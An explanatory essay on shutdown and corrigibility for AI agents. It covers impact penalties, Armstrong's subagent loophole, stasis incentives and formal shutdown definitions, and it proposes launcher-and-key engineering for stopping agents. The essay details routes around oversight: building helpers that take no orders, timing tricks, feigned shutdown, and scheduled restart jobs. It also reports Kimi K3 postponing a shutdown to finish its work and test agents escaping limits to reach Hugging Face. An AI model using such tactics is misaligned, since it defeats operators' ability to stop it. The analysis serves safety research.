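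| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| None | disables the switch |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, with rollouts | accepts shutdown |
| AUP, inaction baseline, with rollouts | accepts shutdown |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, one step ahead only | disables the switch |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | disables the switch |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | disables the switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | disables the switch |

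An agent that is off cannot achieve any of AUP's auxiliary goals. So if doing nothing leads to shutdown, staying on counts as a large gain in the agent's ability to achieve them, which AUP penalizes. Relative reachability and the version of AUP that penalizes only losses failed to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch, because disabling it does not reduce what the agent can do.

An example from Turner and colleagues shows why looking one step ahead isn't enough. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step. With the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, which they calculate is worth 249. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1. If the penalty is instead computed with a rollout that keeps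 the agent inactive until the shutdown has happened, it is about 250.

If we divide the penalty by the value of doing nothing, as AUP does, and apply its default weight of 0.67, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.003 with the one-step comparison and 0.67 with the rollout. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but also ends the run, which subtracts another 0.67. Disabling the switch therefore gains the agent about 0.33 overall with the one-step comparison and loses it about 0.34 with the rollout. By the same calculation, an agent with a weight below about 0.5 would disable the switch even with rollouts.

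The result supports adding AUP to an agent with an ordinary goal, which might otherwise resist being switched off. But it comes from one very small world, and the penalty doesn't distinguish an operator's decision from an accidental power cut. Each run also ended at shutdown, so the experiment couldn't have detected a flood that began afterward.

### What an agent can achieve when it is off

AUP can fail to penalize a flood that starts after shutdown, because of the same feature that protects the switch. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a terminal state in which the agent can achieve nothing. Suppose Mickey is going to switch the broom off at noon whatever it does, and the broom sets the valve to open at ten past. By then, the attainable value of every auxiliary goal is zero with or without the flood, so the flood adds nothing to the penalty even if the broom simulates it perfectly.

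Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being off for that step. Their rollouts then measure what the agent could achieve if it started acting again. If designers modeled a long shutdown the same way, the flood would count toward the penalty, because a broom that woke in a flooded workshop could no longer keep the floor dry. But this version would do little to protect the switch, because it treats an agent that is off as only pausing, so disabling the switch barely changes the agent's measured abilities.

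A terminal state causes more trouble for a shutdown-seeking agent. Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having an incentive to shut itself down, and AUP discourages an agent from shutting itself down. If the agent would otherwise stay on, pressing its own button reduces every auxiliary goal from its full value to zero and incurs a penalty equal to the full weight λ. If shutdown is worth 1 point, the agent still presses the button at a weight of 0.67. At 1.2 it never does, so shutdown no longer works as Conitzer's safety valve.

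The penalty also would not make the agent choose a gentle way to shut down. Blowing itself up along with a city would reduce its ability to achieve every auxiliary goal to zero, just as pressing the button would, so both final acts would receive the same penalty. Any difference in penalty would have to come from the preparations.

For a shutdown-seeking agent, it is therefore better to measure what the agent could achieve if somebody turned it back on. Quietly pressing the switch would then incur almost no penalty, while setting off a bomb or causing a delayed flood would incur a large one. The penalty would no longer protect the switch, but that matters less here because this agent has no wish to disable it. Neither paper tests a shutdown-seeking agent with this penalty, which would still work only if the auxiliary goals included some that the flood or the bomb makes harder to achieve.

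### A helper that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged

Each of these versions of the penalty measures the abilities of one agent. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent could therefore build a powerful subagent without incurring the penalty.

His earlier post *Appendix* (2020) describes a simple case, in which a robot earns its reward by pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and entering one lets the robot teleport anywhere from then on. The designers want to keep the robot from gaining this power, so they choose a single auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the goal's value is 0.729 when the robot needs three moves to reach the red button and 0.81 when it needs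 two. Moving one square closer to a teleporter therefore changes the value by 0.081. If the penalty for such changes is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

But the agent could build a second robot from materials beside it. While building, the agent stays two moves from a teleporter, and its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter and use it. Its measured ability doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty for building. It then does nothing forever, which has a penalty of zero under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks to a teleporter, gains its power and presses the blue button. The agent does better this way whenever the walk would have taken at least three turns longer than the construction.

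In Armstrong's example, the robot attaches the helper's legs last and programs it to stay still for its first two turns, so that it can't get in the robot's way. More generally, the robot programs the helper to keep the robot's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal unchanged if the robot ever pursues that goal, and otherwise to do whatever serves the task. Since the robot never pursues the auxiliary goal, the helper is soon free to do whatever serves the task.

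The last step of Armstrong's scheme is to do nothing forever, which an agent does once it is shut down. An AUP agent could build its helper, then accept its own shutdown, as it did in Correction, without incurring a penalty at either stage.

Inaction rollouts close part of the gap. They simulate a future in which the maker does nothing, which is also what really happens, so the helper can't behave well in the simulation and badly outside it. The helper must avoid actually changing its maker's measured ability, but this is a weaker restriction than the one on the maker, which must avoid being in a position to press the red button. In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot that starts eight moves from the red button has to take a long winding corridor so that it never gets closer. A helper can take the short corridor past the button, because its maker is still eight moves away.

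This trick works only if the helper doesn't take orders from its maker. If the maker could get the button pressed in one move by telling the passing helper to "go south", the maker's ability would increase sharply and the penalty would apply. A penalty on gains can therefore reward an agent for giving up control of what it builds. Holtman's stoppable petrol line was safe because it obeyed a signal from the main agent.

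A penalty on losses is harder for a helper to defeat. If the robot gives its helper the only set of legs, the robot can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty unless the helper will go there on command. Armstrong concludes that subagents mostly defeat AUP's limit on power but do much less damage to relative reachability, which is meant to keep options open. But Correction gave the opposite ranking for the off-switch, because the agent accepted shutdown only when the penalty covered gains, which a helper can hide.

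### Attempts to close the loophole

Designers could add the helper's abilities to the penalty, but they would have to identify the helper first. Armstrong points out that the helper needn't have a mind and could even be a boulder rolling down the corridor. Calculating what the boulder could achieve would require modelling it as if it could choose to turn south.

A commenter on Armstrong's post considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the agent would be penalized for any high level of attainable value, but rejected this because the agent would then have a reason to stop people around it from getting too good at the auxiliary goals. The problem is that the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. The commenter expected that more complicated environments would need more complicated measures, like the rules that decide whether parents are responsible when their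 son breaks a vase. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction.

Another fix is to make the agent's own task the only auxiliary goal, so that building a helper that made the task much easier would directly raise the penalty. But the agent can avoid this penalty too, through careful timing. Suppose the helper takes five turns to build, and the agent programs it to wait one turn if it is finished on time and to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. At every stage of construction, the helper will start work at the same moment whether the agent carries on or pauses for a turn. The agent's prospects are equally good either way, so carrying on adds no penalty.

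None of this shows that a trained agent would find such a plan. The agents in *Correction* could only move or stand still. With dozens of auxiliary goals, a helper would have to preserve its maker's ability on all of them, and the materials it used might themselves be useful for some. A reader of *Appendix* also objected that building something able to weaken its maker should incur a large penalty unless the weakening is reversible. Armstrong answers the general worry by arguing that a more capable agent has more ways to satisfy many constraints at once, and that it only has to get the penalty below what it would incur by doing the work itself, not down to zero.

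An agent can also exploit the loophole without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions to lower its measured ability. If the robot in the corridor fixes its legs so that it can't turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer step onto the button. The penalty measures only what the robot could do next, so whatever it does on the way counts for less.

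### Backups and a world held still

Measuring an agent's impact against inaction is unreliable when another agent would act in its place. *Low impact*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, credits Armstrong with noticing a case in which two AIs normally share a task, but either would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each finds that the world would be almost the same without its own contribution, and concludes that it has almost no impact.

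Suppose two brooms together put 1,000 liters of water on the workshop floor, which would be dry if neither had acted. Either broom alone would have put 1,000 liters there. Each broom's penalty is based on the difference its own actions made, which is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 liters.

If Mickey switches off one broom, the other brings the rest of the water, which is also why each broom gets a penalty of zero. A low measured impact can therefore mean that an agent is harmless or that it is replaceable, and an operator would respond very differently in each case. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real example of replaceable agents. One agent refused to take part and the attack went ahead without it, so an inaction baseline might have given many of the roughly 700 attackers very small penalties.

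Designers could calculate one penalty for both brooms if they knew which agents belonged together. This is harder to know when an agent creates its own backup. In an example from Arbital, an agent builds a backup during its first task. The pair does only what the agent would have done alone, so the backup seems to add no impact. When the second task arrives, neither agent is penalized for doing the work, because the other would have done it anyway.

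The agent could instead take into account that its backup will hide the impact of later tasks. But planning across tasks gives it other incentives. It might persuade its programmers to give it tasks that score as less impactful, or use the first task to install a weather-control system so that its later actions wouldn't disturb the weather.

The weather-control system is an example of what Arbital calls a stasis incentive. An agent that wants the world to stay close to a baseline may do a great deal to keep it there. Arbital's other examples include an AI that alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, and one that spreads across galaxies to hold everything else in its expected state. These are extreme versions of what the robot did when it took the sushi off the belt to preserve the starting state.

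An expected shutdown could make this worse. An agent that expects to stay on can correct deviations as they occur, but one that expects to be off at noon has to leave something behind to correct later ones. If its objective counts what happens in the afternoon, leaving a machine that holds the workshop in its baseline state might bring a smaller penalty than shutting down without one. The stepwise baseline mostly removes this motive, but also the agent's reason to close a door it has left open.

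### Combining a penalty with a switch

Nayebi proposes giving an agent five separate objectives in strict priority order. From highest to lowest, they are waiting for human approval, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. He sets the weights so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on the objectives above it. He proves that in a single round the best policy meets all the 2015 requirements except the one about subagents, and he reports a further theorem for agents that act repeatedly and create other agents.

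Keeping the switch separate from the impact penalty avoids some of the trouble with AUP. In Nayebi's model, the world keeps changing after the agent is off, and the penalty compares features of the world instead of the agent's abilities. One such feature could be "the floor is dry", which would still be meaningful after shutdown. But the single-round penalty covers only one step ahead, so it would miss the valve unless the designers also included a feature such as "no timer is running". The design also doesn't suit a shutdown-seeking agent, because the design's top objective penalizes the agent as much for switching itself off as for acting without approval.

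An impact penalty can keep the broom from flooding the workshop while Mickey is asleep and can't switch it off. It can also penalize the broom for a valve that opens after the broom has stopped, provided that the broom foresees the flood and the penalty still counts it after shutdown. But if the broom has built a second broom that doesn't take orders from it, the first may incur almost no penalty and may stop as soon as Mickey asks, while the second goes on carrying water.

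## What a general shutdown property would have to cover

A general shutdown property would have to cover an agent and everything it has built or started, and keep the agent's impact low after the stop. An agent that accepts its own off-switch is not enough, because what it started may keep running. No existing definition covers all of this, but the examples of floods, hoses and extra brooms suggest what a complete one would include.

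### Six requirements

The stop has to reach every subagent, copy and automatic process the agent has started. Otherwise Mickey can stop one broom while 31 keep working, or stop all 32 and leave a hose running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares emergency stops on escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents. An escalator's button stops the whole machine, but an AI agent may work through several companies' computers at once, and each company can stop only its own part. Tasks the agent has scheduled and instructions it has sent also remain in effect after the stop.

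Operators have to be able to stop the parts of a system one at a time or all together. They need a collective stop because the parts can multiply faster than operators can stop them individually. Without individual stops, they would have to end all the useful work to deal with one faulty part. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

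After an agent shuts down, whatever it leaves behind should have little effect on the world. This requirement covers effects that begin after the shutdown, such as a flood from a valve left on a timer. Since the shutdown order may come at any moment, the agent has to meet the requirement throughout its work.

Stopping midway also has to be safe. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat and pressure, so cutting the power can cause the accident the operators wanted to avoid. Machinery standards therefore distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop followed by a power cut. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act is rarely more specific. Of the forty laws and policies on AI that he surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop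 or what it must preserve.

The agent must keep the switch working and neither seek nor avoid its use. A safety system can fail long before anybody needs it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The ban on seeking shutdown is more controversial. Thorstad drops it and ties his version of the problem to particular circumstances, because the desirable behavior may depend on them. A narrower ban would address most of his concern. Under it, the agent could honestly report that it had become dangerous, but could not deceive or harm anyone to get itself stopped.

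Finally, the property has to pass to whatever the agent builds, and to whatever that builds in turn. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing it on, it would have only an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a modified goal that should make an agent accept updates and build only agents that also accept them. This goal scores each action by the long-run value the agent would expect if it rejected updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate score, so it gains nothing by trying to prevent updates.

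### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person orders a shutdown, the agent and all its subagents are certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse on average, given what the person knows.
- **Caution:** on average, shutting down leaves the person no worse off than a neutral outcome, which scores 0.

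They prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that its average score is at least 0. The vigilant person orders a stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the obedient agent complies, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which caution ensures would score at least 0.

Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has taken over an electricity network and nobody else remembers how to run it. With invented numbers, letting the agent continue scores −5 and stopping it scores −100. A vigilant person would let it continue, although both outcomes are worse than if it had never started. Caution rules this agent out because stopping it scores below 0. To satisfy caution, the agent would have had to keep a human team able to run the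 network from the day it took over.

Caution therefore limits what an agent does long before anyone orders it to stop. It covers the flood on Mickey's floor, and also the valve that opens later if Mickey's utility function includes what happens after the shutdown. But caution depends on an average, which can hide a rare disaster. If stopping scores 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −90 in the other, the average is 0.09 and the agent still counts as cautious.

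Good deeds can also offset bad ones. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A requirement that allows this offsetting is weaker than one that demands an abortable plan, whose net impact must be low.

Vigilance depends on the person as well as the agent. If Mickey is asleep, a broom that keeps pouring water onto the floor fails the condition, because stopping would be better and he gives no order. To meet it, the broom would have to wake him or stop. However, the definition allows an agent to seek shutdown. An agent that always stops immediately is shutdown instructable as long as stopping is harmless.

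Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a test of control. An agent passes if, after any change in the person's wishes that left them vigilant, it would still serve them at least as well as shutting down would. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user orders. It fails the test even though it shuts down whenever shutdown is best for the user, because a user who wanted it to obey would be worse off than if it had shut down.

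The definition describes behavior but not how to produce it. Soares and colleagues showed that utility indifference gives an agent no reason to sacrifice any score to include a stop function in the construction machinery it programs. *Human Control* analyzes a later method, causal indifference, that does give it a reason. The agent adds two expected scores, one if something forced the button to stay unpressed and one if something forced a press, and ignores any influence it has over which happens. In the earlier construction example, leaving out the stop function scores 100 − 1,000,000 and including it scores 99.9 + 0, so the agent includes it. Causal indifference still gives the agent no incentive to keep its operators properly informed.

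### Shutdown as a state with no exit

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, define shutdown as entering a state that designers have marked as safe and that the agent can never leave. Designers could, for example, mark a state as safe only if the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment, or only if it shut down without creating any remote subagents. Gunter and colleagues warn that subagents may be difficult to quantify in practice.

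Designers could easily state a general shutdown property this way by marking only the states in which every broom is off and the floor is dry, but they would still have to recognize those states.

Gunter and colleagues mainly ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so after its surroundings change slightly. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible score reaches a safe state in at most *N* steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar world, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in at most *N* + 1 steps on average. The theorem requires that no unsafe state closely resemble a safe one.

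Without that requirement, an agent may "play dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown and leaving it later. If it has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, it stays there for 1,000 steps on average. Someone who watched it for 100 steps would see nothing wrong about 90% of the time. A software agent could do something similar by scheduling a job to restart it next week.

Gunter and colleagues drop shutdown instructability's requirements that an agent stop when asked and ensure that someone asks at the right time. Designers can keep the caution condition by marking only harmless shutdowns as safe. An agent may therefore resist for a while, or do harm, and still count as safe because it eventually stops.

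In one of their illustrations, every step carries a 1-in-*N* chance of shutdown, so any agent stops within *N* steps on average. With *N* = 1,000, the agent could still have a 37% chance of running after 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that few people would consider this an adequate solution to AI safety. The theorem is more useful for checking whether a good definition of shutdown still holds after deployment than for providing one.

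### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority, with low impact above the task. He uses separate objectives because he proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 desiderata in every world that has an off action, a way for the agent to replace its rewards with larger ones, and disasters that its reward function scores positively.

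Nayebi's definition for agents that act over many rounds comes closest to the full list. The agent must shut down when a person chooses, and must not disable, hide or press the switch. It must not increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. Every agent it creates must meet the same conditions. Nayebi ensures this by having the action that starts a new agent copy the parent's objectives into it.

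This works for agents that the parent starts through that action, but it doesn't cover a hose. The many-round model also freezes the whole world, including the subagents, after a shutdown. It therefore assumes that one shutdown stops everything, which engineers would have to arrange, and it leaves no time for a delayed flood.

Because the ranking is strict, it matters what the impact measure counts. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1, the weight on impact has to be more than 20 times the weight on the task. A cook who followed this ranking couldn't break an egg if the measure counted broken eggs. Nayebi also offers a version that ignores impacts below a threshold, which would let the cook break eggs but would also allow any other side effect that small.

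The 2025 version of Nayebi's paper compared the agent's effects with a world in which nothing changed, so a customer eating sushi could have counted as one of the agent's effects. The 2026 version uses the stepwise baseline.

The single-round guarantee is strong. If the agent learns its objectives slightly wrong, the bound on its chance of failing rises only in proportion to the error. The many-round guarantees are much weaker because of their assumptions. Let α₄ be the weight on low impact, γ the discount per round, and B_max the sum of the weights on the four safety objectives plus the most that the task can contribute. The theorem requires the safety margin for low impact to exceed

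2 × B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

That margin is less than α₄, while B_max is more than 4α₄ because three of the other weights are larger than α₄. So the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. An agent with this discount values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so it hardly plans ahead.

The bound on failure then multiplies the agent's errors by more than 1 + 9 + 9² + …, with one term per round. Over ten rounds the multiplier exceeds 400 million, so the bound is uninformative unless the errors are extremely small. The separate bound on losing control is also weak, because even after 100 rounds without a failure, it allows the chance that people ever lose more than half their control to be as high as 99.9%. The guarantee of net benefit holds only if every safe round has the highest possible task value and the agent makes no errors. An agent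 built this way might still behave well for many rounds, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

Nayebi proves that no general method can check whether an arbitrary altered agent will misbehave. To see why, suppose an attacker writes an agent that runs some program and disables its own off-switch if the program finishes. A method that could always predict whether such an agent would misbehave could also predict whether any program would finish, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

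Nayebi proves that a computer can check a limited number of steps in a reasonable time. But if each step takes a second, a check of a million steps covers less than 12 days, so a job that starts after two weeks would pass. Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by refusing to run arbitrary programs. If a helper's permission to run expires after ten minutes and the machine enforces the limit, nobody has to predict whether the helper would have stopped by itself.

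### How the candidates compare

| Requirement | *Human Control* | Gunter and colleagues | Nayebi, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reaches everything | Subagents, but not automatic processes | Only if designers build it into "safe" | Assumed by the model |
| Parts stop singly and together | One stop for all | No | Agents obey their own stops; a collective stop is assumed |
| Low impact afterwards | No, but average harm can't exceed average good | Only if designers build it into "safe" | Penalty looks one step ahead |
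| Safe to stop midway | Yes, on average | No, since the agent may choose when to stop | Assumed in the proof of benefit |
| Switch keeps working | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent neither seeks nor avoids a stop | May seek it | May seek it or resist for a while | Yes |
| Property passes on | Subagents must stop when ordered | Only if designers build it into "safe" | Yes, by copying objectives |

Yudkowsky's 2022 principle included both individual and collective stops, and none of the three definitions fully provides for both. Designers could combine the definitions, for example by pairing Nayebi's rule about new agents with caution at every step. But they would still have to decide which effects and processes a stop should cover.

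### Effects, people and half-finished work

Everything an agent does leaves traces, so a general shutdown property can't require all the agent's effects to end. *Human Control* suggests that when an agent shuts down, it should ideally "cease its influence on the world" and responsibly return control to the user. Taken literally, ceasing its influence would require Mickey's broom to empty the cauldron it filled.

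It makes more sense to distinguish running processes from results. The hose is a running process, so shutdown should turn it off. The full cauldron is the result Mickey wanted, so it should stay full. The water on the floor is an unwanted result that can't be switched off, so the broom has to avoid spilling it.

A shutdown property that covered everything an agent helped cause would be too broad. If a neighbor sees Mickey's broom and enchants one of her own, his broom has helped cause hers. But his broom didn't build or start hers, and his stopping word shouldn't stop it. The case is less clear if Mickey's broom left a spell book on her doorstep because a second broom would be useful.

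One possible test is whether the agent acted in order to start the process. But this requires judging the agent's intentions, and Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability by behavior partly because behavior is easier to test. A more practical rule might cover processes that the agent could have foreseen and easily prevented.

People the agent has recruited raise a different problem, because nobody should be able to switch them off. Suppose an agent has persuaded twenty volunteers to copy files for it. Shutting it down can include cancelling the passwords it gave them, withdrawing its requests and telling them that the agent is off. If the property also required the volunteers to stop, the agent would have a reason to manipulate them into stopping. It would be better to require approval before the agent recruits anyone, but shutdown instructability doesn't require this. It prevents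 the agent from manipulating the person who can shut it down out of ordering a necessary stop, but it allows other manipulation if the agent does enough good to outweigh it.

Some work is worse left half-done than finished or never begun. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records, which takes an hour, and stopping partway would leave both the old and new copies unusable. If it is told to stop partway, the agent could halt at once, finish the job or restore the old records. Letting it choose gives it an excuse to carry on, as Kimi K3 did when it postponed a verified shutdown to submit its work.

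Chemical plants rely less on judgment during a shutdown. Perez describes how engineers design the sequence in advance and qualified operators carry it out. Many plants also move toward a safe state automatically when they lose power. The agent moving the records could similarly work in five-minute batches, each of which either finishes or leaves the old records untouched. Its operators could allow five minutes for an orderly stop and then cut the power, even if the agent claimed it had unfinished work. If a job can't be divided this way, the agent shouldn't start it unless people are ready to take over.

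### Whether the boundary requires knowing what is bad

Carey and Everitt raise a serious objection to their own definition. Vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could build an agent that maximized it, and they would have much less need for an off-switch. Gwern's dilemma about what counts as the agent leads to a similar problem. An off-switch is supposed to protect people when designers have got the agent's values wrong, so it shouldn't require designers to specify those values correctly.

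The objection is correct about part of the list, because whether stopping midway is safe and whether the remaining effects matter depend on what people care about. The other requirements depend much less on this. *Human Control* points out that obedience isn't value-laden, although the agent has to understand what shutdown is. Engineers can test whether a stop reaches the programs an agent has started, individually and together, without knowing whether any of them are harmful.

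For the requirements that do depend on values, a rough boundary may be enough if the task is limited. Carey and Everitt suggest that AUP and future-task bonuses could approximate caution. To help keep people vigilant, designers could have AI advisers debate a plan or train the agent to explain the plan's consequences. Carey and Everitt don't settle when such methods would be close enough to ensure safety.

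Extending their proof gives a partial answer. Suppose the agent is obedient and cautious, but with probability *q* the person fails to order a necessary stop. If each failure lowers the score by at most *D* compared with stopping, the agent's average score is at least −*qD*. With a 1% chance of failure and a broom that can do at most $500 of damage, the average loss is at most $5. The same 1% would be unacceptable for an agent that could cause a catastrophe. Carey and Everitt require vigilance with certainty because, without a limit on *D*, the loss from a single lapse could be arbitrarily large.

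A rough boundary can be good enough, but only when something else limits the damage, such as a spending cap, access to only a few machines or no internet access. Those limits can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face.

Designers also can't always reduce the risk by making a shutdown cover more. Although stopping too many brooms only delays a bath, shutting down too much of an electricity network could put people in danger.

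### The broom and a software agent

Before fetching any water, a broom with the general shutdown property would give every broom it animated its own stopping word and a shared word that stopped them all. It would fit the hose with a tap that closed unless a broom held it open, so that the water stopped when the brooms did. It would also move Mickey's spell book to a high shelf, out of the water's reach. Any broom it animated would have to take the same precautions, and no broom could change the stopping words or spill water to make Mickey use one.

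The spell could also expire after two minutes unless Mickey renewed it. In the earlier example, each of 32 brooms had a 1% chance of ignoring the collective order, which left a 27% chance that at least one kept going. If the time limit also failed for 1% of brooms, independently of the first fault, the chance that at least one kept going would fall to 1 − 0.9999³², or about 0.3%. A single fault that disabled both safeguards would remove most of this benefit.

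The time limit would also help if Mickey fell asleep. A broom that brings 10 liters every 30 seconds could spill at most 40 liters after he last renewed the spell, compared with the 1,000 liters that flooded the workshop.

Suppose a company's software agent is converting an archive of video recordings. It starts 40 jobs on rented machines, schedules another job to run every night, and emails a contractor to ask for missing files. On Friday evening an operator stops the agent. Its own process ends, but the 40 machines keep running at $3 an hour each until somebody notices on Monday morning, 60 hours later. By then they have cost $7,200, and the nightly job has run three times.

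Ordinary engineering could prevent most of this. The agent could start every job by requesting it from a launcher, a separate program that the agent couldn't alter. The launcher would record each job and give it its own digital key, so operators could cancel one key or all of them. If each key expired after ten minutes without renewal and the machines using it then switched off, the 40 machines would cost at most $20 after the stop. The nightly job, and anything it started, would need keys from the same launcher. Each job would write to a new file and replace the original only when the conversion was complete, so stopping midway wouldn't damage a recording.

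This arrangement doesn't require the agent to have shutdown as a goal. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until a program acts on it. Operators can stop that program by revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs.

A general shutdown property would also have to cover who can give the order. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges.

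The launcher couldn't take back the email to the contractor. It could send a cancellation that the operators had written in advance, and the contractor could decide what to do. It also couldn't stop a script that one of the jobs had copied to somebody else's server, if the script no longer needed a key. The operators would have to prevent the job from copying it, or ask the server's owner to remove it.
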